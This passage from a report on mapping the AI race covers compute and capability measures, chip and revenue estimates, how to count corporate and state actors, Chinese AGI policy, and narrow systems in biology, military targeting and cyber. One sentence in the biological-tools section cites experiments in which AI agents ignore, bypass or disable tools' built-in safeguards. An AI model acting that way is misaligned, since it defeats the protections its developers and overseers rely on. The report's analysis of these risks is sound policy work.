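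One reason is post-training. A developer first pretrains a model to predict enormous amounts of text, then improves it with post-training, for example by rewarding correct solutions to problems. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. Less than a month later, it released R1, which it made by post-training V3 to reason at length. R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3, a gain that usually takes nearly six months. Epoch AI treats the two as one model in its count of training runs.

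OpenAI's models show the same thing at a larger scale. According to Transformer, GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's rough estimates of their total training compute are almost equal, at 6.6 and 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, yet GPT-5 scores 12 points higher. OpenAI had found that spending on post-training improved its models more than the same spending on pretraining. That advantage may not last, because the cost of post-training has been catching up with that of pretraining. As it does, a compute count that ignores post-training will become less accurate.

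Distillation causes a different problem. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, so the small model gains abilities even though its own training run may look modest. Dario Amodei specifically said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which suggests that readers of compute figures had begun to wonder about this. The map can miss a capable developer that distilled a rival's model, whereas a company that distilled its own large model is already on the map.

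Neither compute counts nor the index can cover models that a developer keeps private, such as the one behind OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem. Both would leave out a company that never released anything.

### Chips, money and staff

A company that does not yet have a model to test still needs computers and people. Large computer purchases and large-scale hiring are hard to hide, so a map based on resources can include the company at this stage.

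The best public figures on chips come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimates how much computing power five American developers used at the end of 2025. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, so a chip that does 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as NVIDIA's H100 counts as 2.3.

| Developer | Central estimate, December 2025 | 90% range |
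|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's stock of chips is the easiest to estimate because the company has published the electrical power of its computers, which was about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI uses these figures to estimate the number of chips. For the other developers, it relies more on financial filings, analysts' figures and its own study of data centres. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders can't see how each parent company divides its chips between its AI laboratory and everything else.

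These figures count the chips each developer uses, whether or not it owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so a list of chip owners would leave out the two developers with the best models. It would include Oracle and CoreWeave, which mainly rent computers to others. Epoch AI estimated that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. The five developers in the table used a little over six million of them.

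Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers five American developers and says that this choice largely reflects how far the research had progressed. The absence of Chinese companies therefore doesn't mean that they lack chips. Anyone who used the table as a list of the world's leading developers would leave out Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

A developer can cross the older thresholds with relatively few chips. An H100 running at 40% of its peak for 100 days performs about 3.4 × 10²¹ operations, so in that time a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 2,900 H100s and one of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29,000. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, could do the larger run with 5% of its chips. A resource rule set at 2,900 chips would therefore include many organisations that do not intend to train a general model.

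Resource figures are more informative about new laboratories. FutureSearch estimated from two contracts that Reflection AI, a start-up with no model in the September index, had secured 0.08 to 0.12 gigawatts of computing capacity. At 3.1 kilowatts per chip, that would power 26,000 to 39,000 of NVIDIA's GB300s, which should be enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. For another new laboratory, FutureSearch found that Google was an investor and cloud partner but could find no figure for the computing capacity Google would supply. Contracts without such a figure show that a developer is serious but can't be used to estimate its size.

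Developers' finances are easier to track than their chips. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Spending on that scale is good evidence that a company is trying to lead, but a company with low revenue may be trying to lead too. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, yet four Chinese developers were within a year of the leader in September. Any revenue test would also exclude Safe Superintelligence, which sells nothing.

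Staff numbers are also hard to compare across developers. For a company like Google, Epoch AI counts only the people in the main AI division. This leaves out lawyers and salespeople elsewhere in the company, while OpenAI's total includes them.

These financial and staff figures come from Epoch AI's database of AI companies, the nearest thing to a ready-made resource map. *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) announced the database, which already recorded nearly $100 billion of funding. Epoch AI has no formal criteria for choosing companies. It prioritises developers of foundation models that are near the frontier or commercially important, but leaves out some important ones, such as Alibaba, because there is too little public data about them. This approach is sensible for a database of revenues, but as an inclusion rule it depends on the judgement of people who know the field, so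 nobody else could apply it and be sure of getting the same list.

### The eight by models and resources

The three kinds of rule give these results for the test cases:

| Organisation | Known model above 10²⁵ FLOP | Points behind the leader, September 2026 | Visible resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 5.4 | About 1.6 million H100-equivalents |
| DeepSeek | No, up to V3.2 | 7.3 | Not among the five developers in the chip estimates |
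| Mistral | Yes | 20.0 | Not among the five developers in the chip estimates |
| Safe Superintelligence | No | No score | $32 billion valuation and a deal to multiply its computing tenfold |
| Isomorphic Labs | No | No score | $2.1 billion raised in 2026 |
| Waymo | No | No score | Alphabet's backing |
| NVIDIA | Yes | 19.4 | Makes the chips that most of the others use |
| Palantir | No | No score | Relies mostly on other firms' models |

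The compute rule counts Mistral but not DeepSeek. The capability rule does the reverse, because Mistral is more than a year behind the leader and DeepSeek is close to it. DeepSeek matters more for most forecasts, so the capability rule works better here.

NVIDIA qualifies as a developer because of a 2024 model that used 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and it is about as far behind in capability as Mistral. Epoch AI's company database classifies NVIDIA as a semiconductor company, which better describes why it matters.

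The index measures general capability, so the lack of a score for Isomorphic Labs and Waymo is not evidence of how good their systems are. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can score low even if it is excellent at its own work. Epoch AI also searched for biology models above 10²⁵ FLOP and found none, so a compute threshold at that level would exclude drug designers, however good their systems were.

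Safe Superintelligence appears only in the last column. Its funding and chip deal are good reasons for a forecaster to include it, but they can't show whether its research works.

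## Deciding what counts as one actor: subsidiaries, states and secret projects

In September 2026, ten developers were within about a year of the leader. Six belong to American companies and four are Chinese, so counting by country of ownership gives two actors. Counting by country of headquarters gives three, because Google DeepMind is based in London. These counts cover the same models and differ only in what the mapmaker treats as one actor.

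The smallest practical unit is the research team. Alibaba's models come from a team called Qwen and ByteDance's from one called Seed. Google had two teams, Google Brain and DeepMind, until it merged them. Teams are the best unit for following techniques, but they rarely control their own money or decide what to sell. The larger units are the company, the corporate group, the alliance of firms tied by investments and contracts, and the country.

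A sensible test is who could make the decision that the map is about. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two teams with the same owner would add less pressure on safety than two independent teams, because each would mind much less if the other won.

### Owners and subsidiaries

Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Waymo, which count as three actors if each company is listed separately and as one if they are grouped under their parent. Grouping them is better for judging resources, since Alphabet can move money between its businesses, but separate entries are better for judging conduct, such as how Waymo's engineers decide its taxis should brake. Separate entries also show that only one of the three trains general models. A table with a row for each company and a column for its parent lets the reader count either way.

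Mergers can change an actor's attributes without changing the number of actors. xAI has been part of SpaceX since February 2026. According to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*, xAI was earning less than $1 billion a year in late 2025. SpaceX earns far more from rockets and satellites, so a revenue test applied to the whole group would have begun to include xAI on the day of the merger, even if it had released no new model. Lists from before and after the merger also use different names, so anyone combining them could count the same developer twice.

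An acquisition can also look like a developer leaving the field. Maluuba, a Montreal company in the 2017 survey of AGI projects, was missing from the 2020 edition because Microsoft had bought and dissolved it. The 2020 edition did include Microsoft's own research group.

### Investors and cloud suppliers

The leading laboratories' ties to their backers are looser than ownership but still strong. OpenAI must pay Microsoft 20% of its revenue through 2030, and Anthropic shares revenue with Amazon and Google, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits 80 billion*.

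For most purposes, a map should still count a laboratory and its backers as separate actors. Google invests in Anthropic and supplies it, but also competes with it through Google DeepMind. Merging the two would hide one of the main rivalries at the frontier, and the merged actor would also have to include Amazon, which backs Anthropic too. In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues listed OpenAI and Microsoft's research group separately and recorded the connection between them. That still seems right, because a share of OpenAI's revenue doesn't let Microsoft decide which models OpenAI trains.

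Microsoft, Amazon and Google belong on a map of who could slow a developer down, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent chips in their data centres. They would belong on it even if they trained no models of their own.

These partnerships also make the companies' revenues harder to compare. When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud platform, Anthropic books the full price as revenue, while OpenAI books only the part it receives. If a customer paid $100, for example, and the platform kept $20, Anthropic would report $100 and OpenAI $80. This difference makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI than it is.

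### When a country is a useful unit

A country is a useful unit when its government controls something that all its developers need, or can make a promise on their behalf. Chips are the clearest case. If the United States exported three million of NVIDIA's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. No single laboratory makes that decision or can sign a treaty. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that on 20 November President Trump said he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, though China's official record of their meeting gives little more detail.

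A country is too large a unit for measuring competition. *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, by Osawa, describes three big Chinese companies from other parts of the technology industry that are now building language models from scratch. Meituan, best known for delivering food, has a model with 560 billion parameters. An entry for "China" covers all of these companies, along with provinces that subsidise their own favoured local companies. It also doesn't show which Chinese developer is closest to the leader, the fact that matters most for the pressure on safety.

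### Is China racing for AGI?

Saying that China is racing for AGI implies both that it wants AGI and that it is hurrying to reach it before the United States. The evidence for the first claim is much better. It also helps to separate the government's plans from companies' statements.

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published in October 2025 by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, argues in detail that China's government is in the race. In 2020 the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. The city adopted measures in 2023 for "exploring new paths toward AGI", and Shanghai started its own AGI programme in April 2025. That month Xi urged the Politburo to "win the advantage" in AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published AI+, a plan for spreading AI through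 the economy, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. The Jamestown Foundation interprets the plan as making AGI part of national modernisation.

Much of this depends on translation and inference. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, and Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, considers the second meaning a safe reading of the government's 2017 plan. Inner Mongolia's 2023 "general AI" contest, another of the Jamestown Foundation's examples, was a competition for AI applications. Xi's remark was about AI as a whole. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute on AI strategy, pointed out in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy* that the AI+ document never mentions AGI. Gong added that the government understands AGI's importance but puts more emphasis on adoption.

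The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 is harder to dismiss, because in it the government calls for exploring ways to develop AGI and lists general-purpose large models separately, so "AGI" can't just mean a chatbot. Qian still describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not convinced that AGI should come first. The plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI, and the government's AI agenda for 2026 prioritizes concrete deployment.

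Several other analysts think China is competing for something else. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* names efficiency, adoption and physical uses such as robots. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes officials as focused on domestic use they can monitor and steer. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further, concluding that the story of China racing for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

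A country may focus on adoption simply because it can't get enough chips. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, calls this an open question in *Two Loops* (2026). In 2024 the commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first, as *Against racing to AGI* recounts.

After the United States relaxed its controls on the H200, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry, according to Brookings. A government rushing to reach AGI would probably have taken every chip on offer, unless it expected a long race in which dependence on NVIDIA was the greater danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that America's decision to sell the chips doesn't look much like racing either.

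Some Chinese companies are much more direct about pursuing AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. According to a leaked transcript reported by a Hangzhou newspaper (林, 2026, *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻*), DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company works only on AGI and that everything else is a by-product. DeepSeek has not officially confirmed the transcript (EconoTimes, 2026, *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research*), but the message fits the company's earlier public statements.

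Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, has described building a "brain" and giving it hands and feet, so that it can learn from acting in the world. Zhang was speaking just before the company sold shares to the public, which is a reason for some scepticism. But Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, says that China is focused on using AI for practical problems.

Public statements can also fail to show what a company is doing. MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. American laboratories would call that a step towards AI that improves itself, but MiniMax barely described it that way.

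On this evidence, the Chinese government wants AGI eventually and pays for some of the research, but has not organised a national race to build it. DeepSeek and Alibaba are trying to build it anyway, so they belong on a forecaster's map whatever Beijing intends. The government should have its own entry because it has power over chips, funding and the export of models.

### What China's companies earn and what they can compute

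Epoch AI found that six Chinese companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. This finding comes from the estimates below, which 张 reports company by company in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*.

| Company | Annualised AI revenue, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | $4 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
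| Z.ai | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | $1 billion |
| DeepSeek | $1 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |

The choice of unit also affects the figures for ByteDance and Alibaba, which mainly cover selling access to models and leave out what AI adds to the companies' other businesses.

Revenue also understates how much people use Chinese models, because other companies can run a model whose weights are public. Z.ai released GLM 5.3 Flash on 26 August 2026, and within a day 12 competitors were selling access to it on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. Z.ai's share of the model's traffic there fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days, while total use grew. Epoch AI estimates that only about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models reaches DeepSeek.

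The gap in computing power is a more serious constraint. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts China's AI build-out at 15–20% of the American level of investment. According to 凤凰网科技's summary of the leaked transcript, *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), Liang said DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of NVIDIA's H-series chips. The smallest of the five American developers in Epoch AI's chip estimates had about 30 times as much. Liang also put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the United States, a more pessimistic estimate than the gap of only about six months implied by DeepSeek's September score on Epoch AI's index.

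Epoch AI studied one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, explain how the researchers estimated its capacity:

1. They looked for buildings with enough cooling for AI chips. One of the campus's three zones has nearly identical buildings but far fewer cooling towers, so they left it out.
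2. From the type, size and number of cooling units on the other buildings, they calculated how much heat the units could remove, and hence how much power the computers could use. The answer was 286 megawatts for four buildings.
3. They checked which buildings were running. Moving fans leave coloured "ghosts" in satellite images, and one image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. Three of the four buildings appeared to be in use.
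4. They used Huawei's chip sales about four months before each building opened to work out which chips were inside, and arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.
5. A 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100, so the total came to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, still far fewer than Colossus 2 has now.

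But 7% of the world's largest data centre is still a lot of computing power. At 40% of peak speed, 81,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks. Huawei's chips might not achieve this in practice. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, guess that Chinese laboratories often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to pretrain large ones.

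Official figures are harder to use. People's Daily's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) gives Inner Mongolia's total capacity as 363,000 petaflops in August 2026. That equals about 183,000 H100s if it counts 8-bit operations, or about twice as many if it counts 16-bit operations, which chips perform more slowly.

### Governments as developers

Fitzgerald and colleagues found no large government AGI project in 2020 and concluded that no government was aggressively pursuing AGI for strategic advantage. Only two of the 72 projects they identified were entirely inside a government. Both belonged to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so a rule that groups projects by parent organization would count them as one. The other three projects led from China were Baidu's and Tencent's research groups and a project on GitHub.

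The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence was founded the same year but isn't on the list. The survey's mainly English-language search could easily have missed it.

China now has several state-backed laboratories with AGI as an aim. Another state-backed laboratory, the Shanghai Innovation Institute, avoids the language of self-improving AI but published research in September 2025 on a system that feeds its experience of using tools back into training. The institute said the system had discovered more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days. The state has also invested in DeepSeek, a private developer. A national AI fund took part when DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan in June 2026, although the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion himself. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) describes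 the round as strengthening Liang's control, so DeepSeek is still better classed as a private company.

That could change if the Chinese government started deciding what companies may release. At an AI conference in Shanghai in 2026, heads of Chinese laboratories said they were under no pressure to stop publishing their models, but Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* cites reports that the government was considering limits on exporting the best ones. If it imposed those limits, a map of who decides whether a model's weights become public would have to include the government as well as DeepSeek.

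The United States has not publicly started the Manhattan Project-style programme that the commission asked for. The closest project in scale is Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres that Trump endorsed, but *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* describes technology companies as its backers. In early 2025 the government also moved to dismiss most federal employees working on AI, which seems inconsistent with starting a state AGI project.

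The Saudi government owns most of Aramco, which also develops AI, so a rule that assigned firms to their controlling owners would add Saudi Arabia to the list of states with a model above 10²⁵ FLOP. WAICO, a new intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, has 29 founding signatories, but its purpose is to help countries with AI infrastructure and skills. It therefore doesn't belong on a map of developers, though it could matter on a map for negotiations.

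### Projects that nobody can see

Every count so far depends on projects leaving some public trace. Fitzgerald and colleagues estimated how many had left none by looking back at 2017. They found six projects whose websites first appeared after that year, according to the Internet Archive, but which had evidently started work earlier. A web search in 2017 would have missed all six. Assuming the same was true in 2020, they suggested that about six active projects were not yet visible.

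This is really an estimate of how long new projects take to set up a website. It can't include a project that stayed secret until 2020 or closed without ever announcing itself, and a military programme might do either. The six were also small companies, so they are little help in estimating how many large projects are hidden. Incomplete searching was a bigger problem than secrecy. Of the 24 listed projects that the first survey missed, only these six had been invisible, and the other 18 could probably have been found.

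Large projects need chips, electricity and staff, and each leaves different evidence:

- Chip sales limit how much computing a country can have. Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026, equal to roughly 690,000 H100s, or 40% of what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. Smuggled and rented foreign chips don't appear in that total.
- Power use and satellite images show where the chips are. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that intelligence agencies could monitor data centres through electricity-grid data, and also keep lists of important organisations and researchers.
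- Job advertisements give clues about intentions. Wu and colleagues found ByteDance asking for experts in NVIDIA's software and, in another advertisement, preferring people who knew Chinese chips. DeepSeek was recruiting for a data centre in Inner Mongolia. None of the advertisements revealed how much computing the companies rented abroad.

These methods are better at finding computing capacity than at showing what it is used for. A satellite image of Horinger can't show whether the computers there are secretly training a model or serving a million chatbot users. A government could also hide a project inside a company's ordinary data centre, where the chips and electricity would attract no attention. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government can't know how China uses its computing power unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

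Small projects leave even less evidence. In the leaked transcript, Liang said that research on getting models to reason step by step needs very few chips and depends mainly on ideas. A small team could therefore make an important discovery unnoticed, though it would probably need many chips to turn that discovery into a leading model.

Overestimating hidden projects is also risky, because a developer that believes it has a hidden rival may cut corners to beat it. Western observers have often overestimated Chinese progress, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*. A map should include an entry for unseen projects only if it also gives an estimate of their likely size and the evidence for that estimate.

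### The eight as companies and as groups

Under the company rule, the eight test cases are eight actors. The group rule assigns each one to whoever controls it and leaves six.

| Organisation | Actor under a company rule | Actor under a group rule |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind | Alphabet |
| Isomorphic Labs | Isomorphic Labs | Alphabet |
| Waymo | Waymo | Alphabet |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the investment firm behind it |
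| Mistral | Mistral | Mistral |
| Safe Superintelligence | Safe Superintelligence | Safe Superintelligence |
| NVIDIA | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| Palantir | Palantir | Palantir |

Safe Superintelligence keeps its own row because NVIDIA is its investor and supplier, not its parent. If every investment merged two actors into one, at most five actors would remain. Under the group rule, any map that includes Alphabet also includes Isomorphic Labs and Waymo, even if the map is meant only for developers of general AI.

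## When a narrow system makes its owner significant

The participants in the Tokyo workshop of 2017 imagined three paths for AI development, and on two of them an organisation with only a narrow system could matter a great deal. Rosa and colleagues describe the paths as follows:

- Transformative AGI: somebody builds a general system that changes society quickly and dramatically. One actor would probably take everything.
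- The "Swiss Army knife": general ability comes from a collection of expert components, each of them narrow. Different companies would control different components, so power would be more evenly balanced.
- Narrow AI: companies race to build the most powerful system for each separate task, and their progress is no sign that AGI is near.

In 2017 the participants' working assumption was that companies were racing to build gradually better narrow AI and competing mainly for talented staff. They doubted that this race would become winner-takes-all, but one of their scenarios for 15 years later was a limited winner-takes-all race for certain narrow capabilities. On this view, the map has to include a company whose specialised system gives it a decisive advantage, but it can leave out one with a slightly better speech recogniser.

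### General ability from many narrow services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) developed an idea like the Swiss Army knife in much more detail. Drexler argued that developers would build AI services that each do a bounded task. Some services would do parts of AI research, including developing new services, so AI could speed up its own progress without any single system rewriting itself. Eventually the services would cover almost everything people can do, and general intelligence would be a property of the whole collection, which Drexler called "comprehensive AI services". A map of that world would need to include many developers of narrow AI, because nobody would own a general system.

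The idea fitted the AI of its time. *Book Review* (2019), a post about Drexler's report on the blog Slate Star Codex, pointed out that Google Translate and AlphaGo were two different AIs, and that there was no reason to write one program to do both jobs.

*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified system. Many tasks are hard to divide among services. The commentator's example was writing the reply itself, which meant keeping an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revising it along the way. It is hard to see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. New tasks would also require a system to choose and combine services, and that system would need a broad understanding of the world. If so, its owner might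 matter more than the owners of the individual services.

Large language models then changed the economics. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the report, uses invented numbers to explain why. Suppose automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion. Ten tasks then cost $10 trillion, and companies automate them one at a time. Suppose instead that a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion. The first task still costs $1 trillion, but all ten cost only $1.009 trillion. Developers therefore have a strong reason to build one general model and adapt it, but only a few firms can afford to.

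The same post claims that a firm whose model used a hundredth of the leader's training compute would have effectively no market share. That looks too strong, because DeepSeek-V3.2 nearly matched Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of the compute. But its broader point about concentration has held up well.

Drexler conceded part of this in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model can translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He still thought the services model described the world fairly well, because companies adapt general models to focused roles. For most office work, then, someone mapping the race can concentrate on the developers of general models. The exceptions are fields where a specialised system does something dangerous or valuable that a general model can't yet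 do alone.

### Biological design tools

Biology has the clearest exceptions. Biological design tools work directly on data such as genetic sequences and protein structures. Some propose proteins that will bind to a chosen target, a common starting point for a drug. Others predict which mutations would help a virus escape the immune system. Vaccine makers can use those predictions to prepare, but someone could also use them to make a pandemic worse.

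Researchers at RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a Global Risk Index of these tools in September 2025. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, explains that they found 1,131 tools from 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced. They looked at what each tool could contribute to misuse, and at how mature and available it was. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the ratings:

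| Rating | Tools | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | High concern |
| Amber | 15 | Needs a case-by-case follow-up |
| Neither | 29 | No immediate action |

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 61.5% of the high-concern tools were fully open source. That is eight of the 13.

Tests of generality miss all of these tools, which can be dangerous without general abilities. Compute thresholds don't help much either. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* describes a database of 1,196 models, nearly all of them specialised. Where estimates exist, training took between 10¹⁷ and 10²⁴ FLOP, and the largest runs were about a hundred times smaller than those for frontier models. Epoch AI thinks progress in biology depends more on good data than on compute. A threshold low enough to catch small biology models would also catch huge numbers of harmless models in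 every other field.

Universities produce most of the publicly documented models, although companies are more prominent among the best-known ones. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argues that self-regulation is less likely to work among so many research groups in different jurisdictions than among a handful of technology companies. Current practice supports this, as Epoch AI found documented safeguards on 95% of frontier language models but on only 1.4% of the other models in its database.

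That low figure overstates the danger, because many tools have little potential for misuse. Even among the 57 advanced tools in the Global Risk Index, about half needed no immediate action. Listing every university with a protein model would therefore make little sense. It is better to start with the tools rated Red and the models on which other developers build. About one in five models in Epoch AI's database is adapted from an earlier one, and 58 of those 253 adapted models come from a single family of protein models, ESM-2. A decision by the developer of such a base model can affect dozens of later tools.

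Listing the developer is most useful before release. Nobody can recall an open-source tool, so afterwards the important decisions belong to others, such as the companies that make DNA to order and can screen customers' requests for dangerous sequences.

Somebody also has to make a dangerous design in a laboratory before it becomes a dangerous organism. Many of the tools are hard to use, because only a specialist understands their inputs and outputs. General models reduce the need for this expertise. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an issue brief from an association of leading AI developers, cites tests in which language-model agents could already choose and operate some biological tools. It also cites experiments suggesting that agents may ignore, bypass or disable a tool's built-in safeguards. Testing the agent and the tool separately could therefore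 miss what they can do together, as could a map that lists only one of them.

Isomorphic Labs belongs on a biological list even though its system has no rating. The company announced its drug design engine in February 2026, after the index came out, and has kept the details secret. Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* quotes Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, calling it "a major advance". The secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to misuse the engine, but also to judge how dangerous it could be.

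The company also matters for defence. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026), a joint statement with Isomorphic Labs, describes a unit at Isomorphic Labs that would use the engine to design treatments during an outbreak. A government preparing for a pandemic would want the company on its map for that reason alone.

### Military targeting software

Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the American armed forces use to find and strike targets, shows how far an organisation's importance can depend on what its software connects to. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes the process:

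1. The software brings satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence into one map. The American command for the Middle East was drawing on 179 data sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision models look for possible targets and put a yellow box around each one.
3. A user selects a target and compares the weapons available by time to strike, distance and fuel.
4. The user orders the strike and watches the result.

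Staff previously moved this information by hand among eight or nine systems. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting unit that had needed more than 2,000 people during the Iraq war. An exercise is easier than a war, so the saving in staff may be smaller in wartime, but it would still matter unless it were much smaller.

In the war with Iran, which began in February 2026, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS estimates that this was ten times what was possible before. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The number of Maven users grew from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September.

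Supporters expect such speed to be decisive. A speaker at a Palantir event argued that hitting a target within seconds of finding it, instead of hours, makes an adversary obsolete (Al-Monitor, 2026). The Iran war is evidence against that. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region almost nine months later. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

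Palantir would be significant even if Maven never won a war, because faster targeting also leads to more mistakes. If one target in a hundred were wrong, 340 strikes a day would include three or four wrong ones, and people would have less time to notice the pattern. Al-Monitor cites media reports that the first day's strikes hit a school in a former military building. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes critics who blame reliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian deaths, though the White House claimed that every target was a legitimate military one. How much the software is to blame is still disputed.

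Maven's power comes from its access to intelligence and weapons, so generality is the wrong test here. A far more general model without that access couldn't strike anything. Maven also isn't purely narrow, because Anthropic's Claude has supplied its language functions, such as answering analysts' questions and finding patterns across thousands of detections. An anonymous official quoted by CSIS estimated that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

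A map of military AI should therefore have separate entries for Palantir, which builds the software, and for the Pentagon, which decides what to attack. Anthropic also belongs on the map while its model is part of the system.

### Cyber operations

A cyber system can do great damage without weapons. If it finds an unknown flaw in widely used software and writes a program to exploit it, its owner could break into every computer running that software until somebody fixes the flaw. A hospital network and a power company may be exposed on the same day because they use the same product.

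A system that finds software flaws can be very narrow. In 2016, years before language models could do this work, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA held a contest in which seven automated systems found flaws in one another's programs and repaired their own without human help. None of them could hold a conversation, but that matters much less for a map of cyber risks than what a system can break into, how much expert help it needs and who may use it.

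These questions are hard to answer from outside. Biologists usually publish their new tools, but a company that sells ways to break into computers keeps the flaws it finds secret, because it can't sell them once they are public. Some important actors will be government agencies or contractors that have never called themselves AI developers. A list made from papers and product announcements would miss them, so anyone mapping the race also needs procurement records and reports from security researchers who investigate attacks.

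The line between narrow and general systems is less clear in cybersecurity than in biology. Finding a software flaw mostly means reading, writing and running code, which general models do very well, so their developers belong on a cyber list alongside the specialists. Defenders need the same skill to repair flaws before attackers exploit them, so an entry should record how an organisation uses its system and whom it allows to use it.

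### Large models that few people would call AGI

Video generators present the opposite problem. A compute rule includes them, but few people would call a company an AGI developer because it makes convincing videos. Epoch AI's 2025 list of 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP includes OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3.

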